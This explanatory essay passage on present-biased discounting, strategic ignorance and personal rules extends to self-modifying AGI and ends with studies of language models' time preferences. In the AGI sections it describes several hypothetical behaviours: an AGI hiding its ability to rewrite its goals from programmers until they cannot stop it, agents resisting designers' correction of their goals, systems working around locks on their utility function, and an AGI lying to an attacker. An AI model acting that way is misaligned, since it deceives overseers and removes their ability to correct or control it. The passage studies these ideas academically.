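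Without a tax, she uses her ticket on the first evening, whatever the show, because waiting is worth only about 0.15 to her. Evaluated the day before, without β, her expected payoff is about 1.19. If she has to pay a tax of 1/8 when she uses the ticket, a poor show is worth 0.125 and waiting is worth at least 0.133, so she skips poor shows on the first two evenings. This raises her expected payoff to about 1.36 after tax. An exponential discounter would skip those shows even without the tax, so the tax would reduce their expected payoff from about 1.48 to 1.36.

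The tax works even though it is the same every evening, and nobody has to check whether the show is good. An earlier deadline wouldn't help her. Heidhues and Strack prove that a (β, δ) agent never wants one if payoffs in each period are drawn independently from the same distribution. An agent may want one if the task gets harder with delay. Suppose a chore takes 0.9 units of effort on the first day, 1 on the second or 1.5 on the third, and the agent has β = 1/2. On the second day she would put it off, because she discounts the third day's 1.5 to 0.75. A second-day deadline would prevent that, and her first-day self would expect a discounted effort of 0.5 instead of 0.75.

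A few well-chosen restrictions can greatly improve a present-biased agent's outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a sophisticated agent collecting rewards may get an exponentially small share of the best possible total. But for any such task with n possible situations, removing at most a fraction ε of the options can guarantee the agent a share of at least a constant times n^(−ε/2). This shows that a good set of restrictions exists, although a person would still have to find and enforce it.

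### Keeping a rule with open eyes

Ignorance, contracts and taxes all change the situation that Self 1 will face. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, argues that people can also resist a temptation while fully aware of it and free to give in, by treating today's choice as a test case for how they will choose in future.

The man who would take 16 immediately over 30 tomorrow will wait if he faces the same choice again in a week and believes he will choose then as he does today. Taking the 16 both times is worth 16 + 16/8 = 18 to him, while waiting both times is worth 30/2 + 30/9, or about 18.3. An exponential discounter would make the same choice as before, because the repetition multiplies the value of both options by the same factor.

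The chooser would prefer to take the 16 today and start waiting next week. Ainslie answers that if the chooser gives in now, he will have less reason to believe that he will wait next time. If he expects to give in later anyway, waiting today has little point. His successive selves are like players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that a later self responds to a lapse by losing confidence that any of them will cooperate, not by punishing the earlier self. Ainslie calls a resolution a personal rule if it survives because a lapse would reduce this confidence.

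Ainslie illustrates this with a smoker who is trying to quit. If an angel tells her that from tomorrow she will smoke a pack a day whatever she does now, she has no reason to resist today's cigarette. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after today, one more cigarette seems harmless. Today's choice seems to matter only when her future is uncertain, and Ainslie infers that it matters as a precedent.

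A personal rule could make strategic ignorance unnecessary. Suppose the man who can smoke every evening takes the nurse's test and learns that his harm is 1.8. Smoking tonight is worth 0.1 to him. But if he believes that one cigar will lead him to smoke every evening, he expects to lose 3.6 from his later selves' smoking, so he declines. If the test shows no harm, he can smoke without breaking the rule. Taking the test and following the rule is worth 0.55 to him, compared with 0 for ignorance and −1.2 for taking the test without a rule. But the rule depends on his confidence in himself, and the runner's case shows how bad news can destroy that confidence.

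Ainslie admits that direct evidence for his theory is hard to get. He describes an experiment in which Kirby and Guastello (2001) offered students five choices, several days apart, between a smaller payment and a larger, later one. Far more students chose the larger payments when they had to make all five choices at once. Some of those who chose one at a time were told that their present choice was the best guide to their later ones, and they were more patient than the others who chose one at a time but less patient than those who chose all at once. This fits the idea that people treat a present choice as a test case for later ones, but these students may also have taken the remark as a hint about what they should do. Rats also became more patient when one choice settled three trials. This suggests that combining rewards can increase patience without much reasoning, but not that rats follow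 rules.

Ainslie thinks the (β, δ) model handles self-control badly. Its agents can prepare for a temptation, but economists often add a separate force of will to explain how they resist one in the moment. He also argues that β can't account for every reversal of preference. People who prefer $50 in one year to $100 in three often don't prefer the $50 when both payments are three years later. None of these payments is immediate, so β multiplies them all equally and shouldn't affect the choice.

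He also objects that combining future rewards has little effect in the (β, δ) model if δ is low. Suppose the man choosing between 16 and 30 has β = 1/2 and δ = 0.6 per day. Waiting is worth 9 to him now, while taking the money is worth 16. Even if he expected to repeat his choice every week forever, this would add less than 0.03 to the relative value of waiting. With pure hyperbolic discounting, distant rewards keep more of their value, so a long series can outweigh an immediate temptation.

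But with δ = 1, one repetition a week later is enough. Taking the money both times is worth 24 and waiting both times is worth 30. Ainslie acknowledges in a footnote that a (β, δ) agent with a high enough δ could treat its choices as test cases. He objects that people have to learn such patience, so a theory of self-control shouldn't start by assuming it.

The (β, δ) model is also easier to calculate with, and it often gives a definite prediction from a person's incentives. Ainslie accepts that his theory gives up such predictions, because a person's choice depends on how she interprets it. The model's advantage is smaller when learning continues, since the smoker then has two equilibria, one in which he takes the test and one in which he refuses it. The basic argument for strategic ignorance doesn't depend on the exact shape of the discount curve, only on the two selves disagreeing about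 what to do with the information.

Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and personal rules*, derive personal rules differently. In their theory, people remember their past motives imperfectly and judge their willpower from what they did. A lapse is evidence of weak willpower and makes later restraint harder. Ainslie notes that they accept most of his own account of personal rules, but considers their assumption about memory a roundabout way to reach it.

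Their theory also suggests that binding oneself has a disadvantage. People have less self-control if external constraints restricted them in the past, presumably because someone who had no choice learns little about her own willpower. Personal rules can also do harm, since people may follow them so rigidly that they become misers or workaholics, or develop anorexia.

A personal rule can even give someone a new reason to avoid information. Ainslie argues that a person who has broken a rule is motivated not to notice, because she can then go on believing that she keeps it. A saver who has resolved to deposit money every month might avoid her bank statement in case it shows that she has missed a month.

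## Would an agent that can rewrite its own goals still avoid the information?

People who expect to disagree with a later self can keep facts from it, bind it or adopt a personal rule, but they can't simply give it different preferences. A computer program might be able to. Miller and Yampolskiy consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine that could handle as wide a range of problems as a person can. They ask what it would do if it had time-inconsistent preferences and could change its own code. When an agent rewrites its own decision rule or goals, this is called self-modification. They knew of no earlier model in which an agent repairs its time preferences this way, and they think this is because people can't do it.

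### Tying the weights to a date

Suppose such an agent weights a payoff t days away by 1/(1 + t) and faces the choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. If it leaves itself alone, it will plan on Monday to wait and then take the 16 on Tuesday. Miller and Yampolskiy's solution is for it to change its weights on Monday to

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday, m is 1. The 16 is available immediately and is worth 16/2 = 8, while the 30 is a day away and is worth 30/3 = 10. These are the same values as on Monday, so the agent waits.

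The change works for any pair of payoffs. A payoff that arrives s days after the change is s − m days away on day m, so its weight is always 1/(1 + s − m + m) = 1/(1 + s). The weight now depends on the date instead of the distance, like the extra weight Strotz gave to champagne on his birthday. If the Tuesday payment is x instead of 16, on both days the agent prefers to wait when x is below 20. An unmodified Self 1 would wait only when x is below 15, so the change removes the disagreement for x between 15 and 20.

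Suppose the agent doesn't know the Tuesday payment but can look it up for free on Monday. If the agent can rewrite its own goals, Self 0 has no strategic reason to keep Self 1 ignorant.

| Tuesday payment | Probability | Value of taking it, seen from Monday | Value of waiting, seen from Monday | Unmodified Self 1, if informed | Rewritten Self 1, if informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 10 | waits | waits |
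| 18 | 0.4 | 9 | 10 | takes it | waits |
| 24 | 0.1 | 12 | 10 | takes it | takes it |

Without the information, Self 1 expects a payment of 13.6 and waits, whether or not the agent has rewritten itself. Waiting is worth 10 to Self 0. Looking up the payment would reduce this to 9.8 for the unmodified agent, so it should stay ignorant. It would raise this to 10.2 for the rewritten agent, so that agent should look. An exponential discounter with δ = 2/3 would make the same choices as the rewritten agent here, because its threshold is also 20 on both days.

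A (β, δ) agent can also rewrite its goals, and its successors will then rank outcomes as exponential discounters do. If the novelist with β = 0.4 could rewrite her goals, Self 1 would write whenever θ was above 0.1, and the friend's verdict would be worth 0.05 instead of −0.0625. The man who can smoke every evening would still smoke tonight if the harm were 1.8, but from tomorrow he would smoke only if it were 0. The test would be worth 0.6 to him instead of −1.2. The naive smoker, who trusted his later selves, also valued the test at 0.6, and self-modification would make that trust correct.

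The rewrite doesn't turn the hyperbolic agent into an exponential discounter, though. Thirty days after the change, it weights today and tomorrow at 1/31 and 1/32, so it would turn down 29 now for 30 tomorrow. An unmodified agent would, on any day, take anything above 15 now over 30 tomorrow. The rewritten agent has become patient because the self that made the change cared very little whether a payoff came in 30 days or 31.

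The outcome also depends on which self makes the change. If the agent waited until Tuesday, it would preserve Tuesday's weights and take the 16. The first self to rewrite the code imposes its preferences on all the others, which strengthens the objection about dictatorship. A person who stays ignorant at least leaves her later self free to act on its own preferences.

### Which weights are consistent

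Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, explain why the rewrite works. They extend Strotz's theorem to agents whose discounting may change with age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the self at time k puts on a payoff at time t. They prove that the agent's plans are consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

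Each later self must use the first self's weights, multiplied by some common factor. Suppose the first self is indifferent between two payoffs on different dates. A later self that weights those dates in a different ratio will strictly prefer one of the payoffs. If the other payoff were slightly larger, the first self would prefer it, but the later self would not.

The unmodified agent fails this test, since it gives Tuesday and Wednesday weights of 1/2 and 1/3 on Monday, but 1 and 1/2 on Tuesday. The rewritten agent passes with a factor of 1. Strotz showed that if the weights depend only on how far away a day is, exponential discounting is the only solution. If they depend on the date instead, any set of weights is consistent. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) mentions another consistent function that, like the rewritten agent's, makes an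 agent look further ahead as it ages.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how badly an inconsistent agent can do. An agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. It gives full weight to the current step and the next, and none to later steps. At every step it would rather collect at the next step, so it never collects anything. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step.

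If the inconsistent agent rewrote itself at the first step, it would collect 2/3 at the second, as its first self wanted. But that self did not care about anything after the second step, so none of its successors would either. The agent's designers might well consider rewriting a poor way to fix the inconsistency.

If the agent is sophisticated but can't rewrite itself, its intrapersonal game has two equilibria. In one, the selves at odd-numbered steps are willing to collect, and in the other, the selves at even-numbered steps are. Lattimore and Hutter see this ambiguity, which also arises in the smoker's case, as another reason for designers to choose time-consistent discounting. They also show that small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in exponential weights, can cause only small losses.

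Their work also reveals a technical problem with Miller and Yampolskiy's formula. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so an agent with no end date would assign infinite value to any steady stream of payoffs and couldn't compare two such streams. One remedy is to raise the denominators to a power slightly above 1, after which the same rewrite works.

### Preserving a goal by changing the code

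The idea that an agent would rewrite its own goals seems to conflict with a well-known argument from Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008), that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent judges any change by its current goals, and a successor with different goals would usually do less to achieve them. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and accepts an arsonist's suggestion that gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against everything it originally wanted.

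The argument applies unchanged to an exponential discounter, at least as far as timing is concerned, because its future selves already rank outcomes as it does. A hyperbolic agent has to change its code to keep its goal. If it leaves the formula 1/(1 + t) alone, Self 1 will rank Tuesday and Wednesday differently from Self 0. Adding m to the denominator preserves Self 0's ranking of future outcomes. Omohundro's reason for protecting goals is therefore also a reason for this agent to modify its code.

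Omohundro allowed for three exceptions. An agent's goals might refer to the way its own utility function is stored, it might save memory by deleting parts it doesn't expect to use, or it might want to make a threat credible to an opponent. Miller and Yampolskiy build on the third. An agent might, for instance, give itself an intrinsic dislike of giving in to blackmail, so that others won't try it. It may also be worthwhile for an agent to change its goals to improve how its own later selves behave, since they are in some sense other agents.

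Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to serve its current one better. Keeping the old goals and only acting as the new ones require may not be enough, they say, because others may react to the goals themselves. They conclude that other agents must be able to observe the change. In the timing case, the agent has another reason to rewrite its goals. Self 0 can't decide to wait on Tuesday, because Self 1 will make that decision. The rewrite changes Self 1 directly, so it would work even if nobody could observe it.

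An agent that has rewritten its goals may still have a strategic reason to stay ignorant when it deals with others. Miller and colleagues describe an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if it isn't sure. If the AGI is known to be unable to lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer weakness from its silence. If the AGI loses 2 from a raid and 10 from the castle's destruction, its expected loss is 5. Miller and colleagues use the game to show that the ability to lie can be valuable, but ignorance would work equally well. If the attacker knew that the AGI had never inspected the castle, it would learn nothing from the AGI's silence and would raid the fields, so the AGI would lose only 2.

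### When an agent chooses to modify itself

Several researchers have turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. Hibbard showed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent which modifies itself only for a strict gain will change neither its utility function nor its temporal discount. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved a stronger result in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and showed how it depends on the way an agent evaluates the future.

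Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to set its utility to the maximum, whatever happens.

| Agent | Which goals does it use to judge the future? | Does it foresee how the change will affect its later actions? | What does it do with the command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | No | Uses it |
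| Ignorant | Its current goals | No | Is indifferent, so it may use it by accident |
| Realistic | Its current goals | Yes | Doesn't use it |

The realistic agent still cares about winning, and it sees that after typing the command it would have no reason to play well. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent will make only harmless modifications, even if it can rewrite itself in any way at any time. Hibbard had shown only that such an agent has some optimal plan without modification, while the new result covers all its optimal plans.

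The theorem assumes exponential discounting, so it doesn't contradict Miller and Yampolskiy. Everitt and colleagues do not analyze a hyperbolic agent, but their distinctions suggest what one would do. If it judges the future by its current weights and foresees that its successors will depart from them, it has a reason to rewrite itself. Without that foresight, it expects its successors to wait for the 30 anyway and sees no point in the change. Self-modification therefore requires the same sophistication as strategic ignorance, and a naive agent will use neither, even with full access to its own code.

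Everitt and colleagues also point out that realistic agents have the drawback of resisting designers who want to correct a badly specified goal. A hyperbolic agent that had fixed its successors' weights would presumably also resist designers who wanted to change those weights.

The guarantee also depends on the agent choosing perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that make small errors, again under exponential discounting. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and tolerates any mistake that loses no more than 0.01 in present value. A loss of 0.1 that occurs 22 steps from now has a present value of just under 0.01, so the agent may accept a modification that leads to it. That loss is ten times the largest one the agent would accept immediately. In the worst case, the possible loss keeps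 growing at this rate, and after about 67 steps the agent may have lost everything it could have achieved.

Tětek and colleagues find no such growth if the agent chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs, goals or discount factor. Such an agent doesn't want to make itself worse by its own standards, so it does no worse than a similar agent that can't modify itself. These are worst-case results, and real agents might do much better. But they suggest that an error-prone agent should be more cautious about rewriting its goals than about declining information. An agent that regrets declining can often look the information up later, but if it makes a mistake in rewriting its goals, its successor may see nothing to correct.

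### Reasons not to rewrite

Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an agent might leave its preferences alone, at least for a while. The simplest is that it can't change them. Its creators may have locked its utility function because they believed it served human needs. The agent would then be in much the same position as a person, and ignorance could again be worth choosing. Omohundro doubted such barriers would last, because he thought a capable system would treat them as problems to solve, perhaps by building other agents to do what it couldn't do itself.

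An agent may also dislike changing itself. Miller and Yampolskiy compare such an agent to a woman who most wants to marry a very charitable person but is unhappy when a spouse puts strangers first. She could stop minding the neglect, but she might feel that this would change too much of who she is. Similarly, an agent might accept a conflict between its goals because it could end the conflict only by giving one of them up. This reason seems weaker when the conflict is purely about timing, since the rewrite doesn't change how the agent ranks outcomes today.

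Delay can also reduce an agent's payoff. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI that wants to capture as much of the universe's resources as it can. Because the universe is expanding, each nanosecond the AGI spends on its own preferences puts some resources permanently out of reach. The agent in the table gets 10 from ignorance and 10.2 from rewriting itself and looking up the payment, so it should stay ignorant if the rewrite itself would reduce its payoff by more than 0.2. But a single rewrite covers every later decision, whereas an agent that relies on ignorance has to avoid each harmful fact separately. An agent that expects many such decisions therefore has more reason to rewrite itself.

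An agent under human control might have a different reason to wait. If it changed its preferences, its programmers might realize that it could abandon the purposes they had given it. It might therefore hide this ability until they could no longer stop it.

The last complication is that the new formula depends on the time since the change, which can differ between copies of the agent. According to the theory of relativity, less time passes for a fast-moving traveler than for someone who stays at home. Suppose one copy of the rewritten agent stays at home while another travels, and they meet again when nine days have passed since the change for the first and only one day for the second. Each can have 25 now or 30 tomorrow. For the copy that stayed at home, these are worth 25/10 = 2.5 and 30/11, or about 2.7, so it waits. For the traveler, they are worth 25/2 = 12.5 and 30/3 = 10, so it takes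 the 25. Miller and Yampolskiy add that a later self might travel to change how much time had passed for it. Most agents are unlikely to face this problem, and they could avoid it by agreeing on a shared calendar.

### Restricting what the successor knows

An agent might also find it easier to bind its successor than to rewrite it. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that the agent could reduce its successor's intelligence and resources, or limit or corrupt the information the successor receives. The successor would know what its past self wanted, share most of its preferences, and know that its past self had been in a much better position to decide. It might therefore follow its past self's instructions for fear of making a worse choice on its own.

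In the table's example, the agent could look up the Tuesday payment on Monday, leave its successor a note that reads "take it" if the payment is 24 and "wait" otherwise, and delete the figure. If the note reads "wait", the successor knows the payment is 8 or 18 and expects about 12.4. This is below 15, so it waits even though it has kept its old preferences. Self 0 gets 10.2, the same as from a full rewrite.

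The note works, and can fail, for the same reason as the doctor's yes-or-no answer to the smoker. If the probabilities of 8, 18 and 24 were 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, a successor who read "wait" would expect about 15.8 and take the money. An agent that could rewrite itself wouldn't have to worry about these probabilities.

Miller and Yampolskiy recognize that the strategy also fails if the successor may face too many different situations for its past self to say what to do in each. A successor that knows too little may make dangerous mistakes. In the example, a single word was enough because the successor had only one decision to make. A successor that had to run a laboratory for a year would need most of the information that the agent wanted to keep from it. Restricting information therefore suits an agent with a few predictable temptations, but one that has to act in an unpredictable world would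 do better to rewrite its goals.

### Would most artificial agents have this problem?

Miller and Yampolskiy claim that an AGI whose utility function emerged unpredictably from its code would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting the future are. This is true if the discount weights depend only on how far in the future an outcome is, because randomly chosen weights would almost never be exactly exponential.

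But weights can also be tied to dates, like those of the rewritten agent, which makes them always consistent. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the year 2100, or one that doesn't discount at all, won't change its mind as time passes. Whether most goal systems are inconsistent therefore depends on which ones we count and how likely we think each is. Some inconsistent systems will also depart from exponential discounting too slightly to do much harm.

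A better argument for the claim is that a system can become inconsistent by combining consistent parts. Suppose one part multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each day of delay and another multiplies it by 0.3. Their average weights for today, tomorrow and the day after are 1, 0.6 and 0.45. The weight falls by 40% over the first day but only 25% over the second, so the combined system is present-biased although neither part is. Averaging equally over all discount factors from 0 to 1 gives a reward t days away a weight of exactly 1/(1 + t). An AGI that adopted a mixture of human preferences, which Miller and Yampolskiy consider possible, could become inconsistent in this way even if every person in the mixture were consistent.

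The same average can be harmless if it represents uncertainty. Suppose an agent discounts only because it may be shut down, and thinks its daily chance of survival is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its chance of surviving t days is then 1/(1 + t), so on Monday it values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10. If it is still running on Tuesday, it uses Bayes' rule to raise its estimated chance of surviving another day from 1/2 to 2/3. The 30 is now worth 20, which is more than the 16, so it waits. After m days its weights are proportional to 1/(1 + t + m), as if it had rewritten itself. The agent therefore has no conflict with its later selves, even though it starts with hyperbolic weights.

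Designers also influence what kinds of agents exist. Tětek and colleagues describe exponential discounting as a standard assumption in artificial intelligence. Some game-playing programs are exceptions because they search a fixed number of moves ahead, like the agent that never collected its reward. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble, presumably because few games have rewards arranged as that agent's were. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) is an early study of hyperbolic agents in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. So engineers can build such agents deliberately, but this doesn't show that they arise by default.

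Even if most goal systems start out inconsistent, those that can repair themselves may not stay that way. Miller and Yampolskiy still urge programmers who can choose an AGI's utility function to pick a time-consistent one, because aligning a machine's values with human needs is already hard even when its successive selves agree.

### What language models' answers reveal

Language models can answer the same questions about money that psychologists ask people. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) estimated models' discount rates with a standard questionnaire. They report that k, the steepness of the curve 1/(1 + kt), was below 0.005 for the models and about 0.013 for people. If the delay t is in days, someone with a k of 0.013 values 100 dollars in 100 days at about 43 dollars today, while someone with a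 k of 0.004 values it at about 71 dollars.

A low k indicates patience but doesn't rule out inconsistency, because a hyperbolic discounter's preferences can reverse at any positive k. The questionnaire can't detect such reversals, since it only offers choices between money today and money later. Step-by-step reasoning also changed the estimates, making a small model more present-biased and a model about twice its size more patient.

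Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could take a deadline into account. The small model had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum about half the time. Its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only some of the strongest commercial ones passed reliably, and some of the smaller models that passed used a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

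Other results are no more stable. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, didn't become steadily more willing to wait as waiting became more worthwhile. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), one explanation for switching from a sooner payment to a later one mentions that people often discount hyperbolically. A model trained on human writing may simply repeat what people say about such choices.

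None of these studies shows that a language model has a lasting goal with present bias built into it. An answer to a hypothetical question about money doesn't commit a model to anything, and the model may have no later self that receives the payment. A better test would use an agent that pursues one task over many days. Researchers could offer it a choice between a smaller, earlier payoff and a larger, later one, first when both were distant and again when the earlier one was due. If its preference reversed, they could then see whether it would give up something to avoid information, or to change its own instructions, before the next choice.
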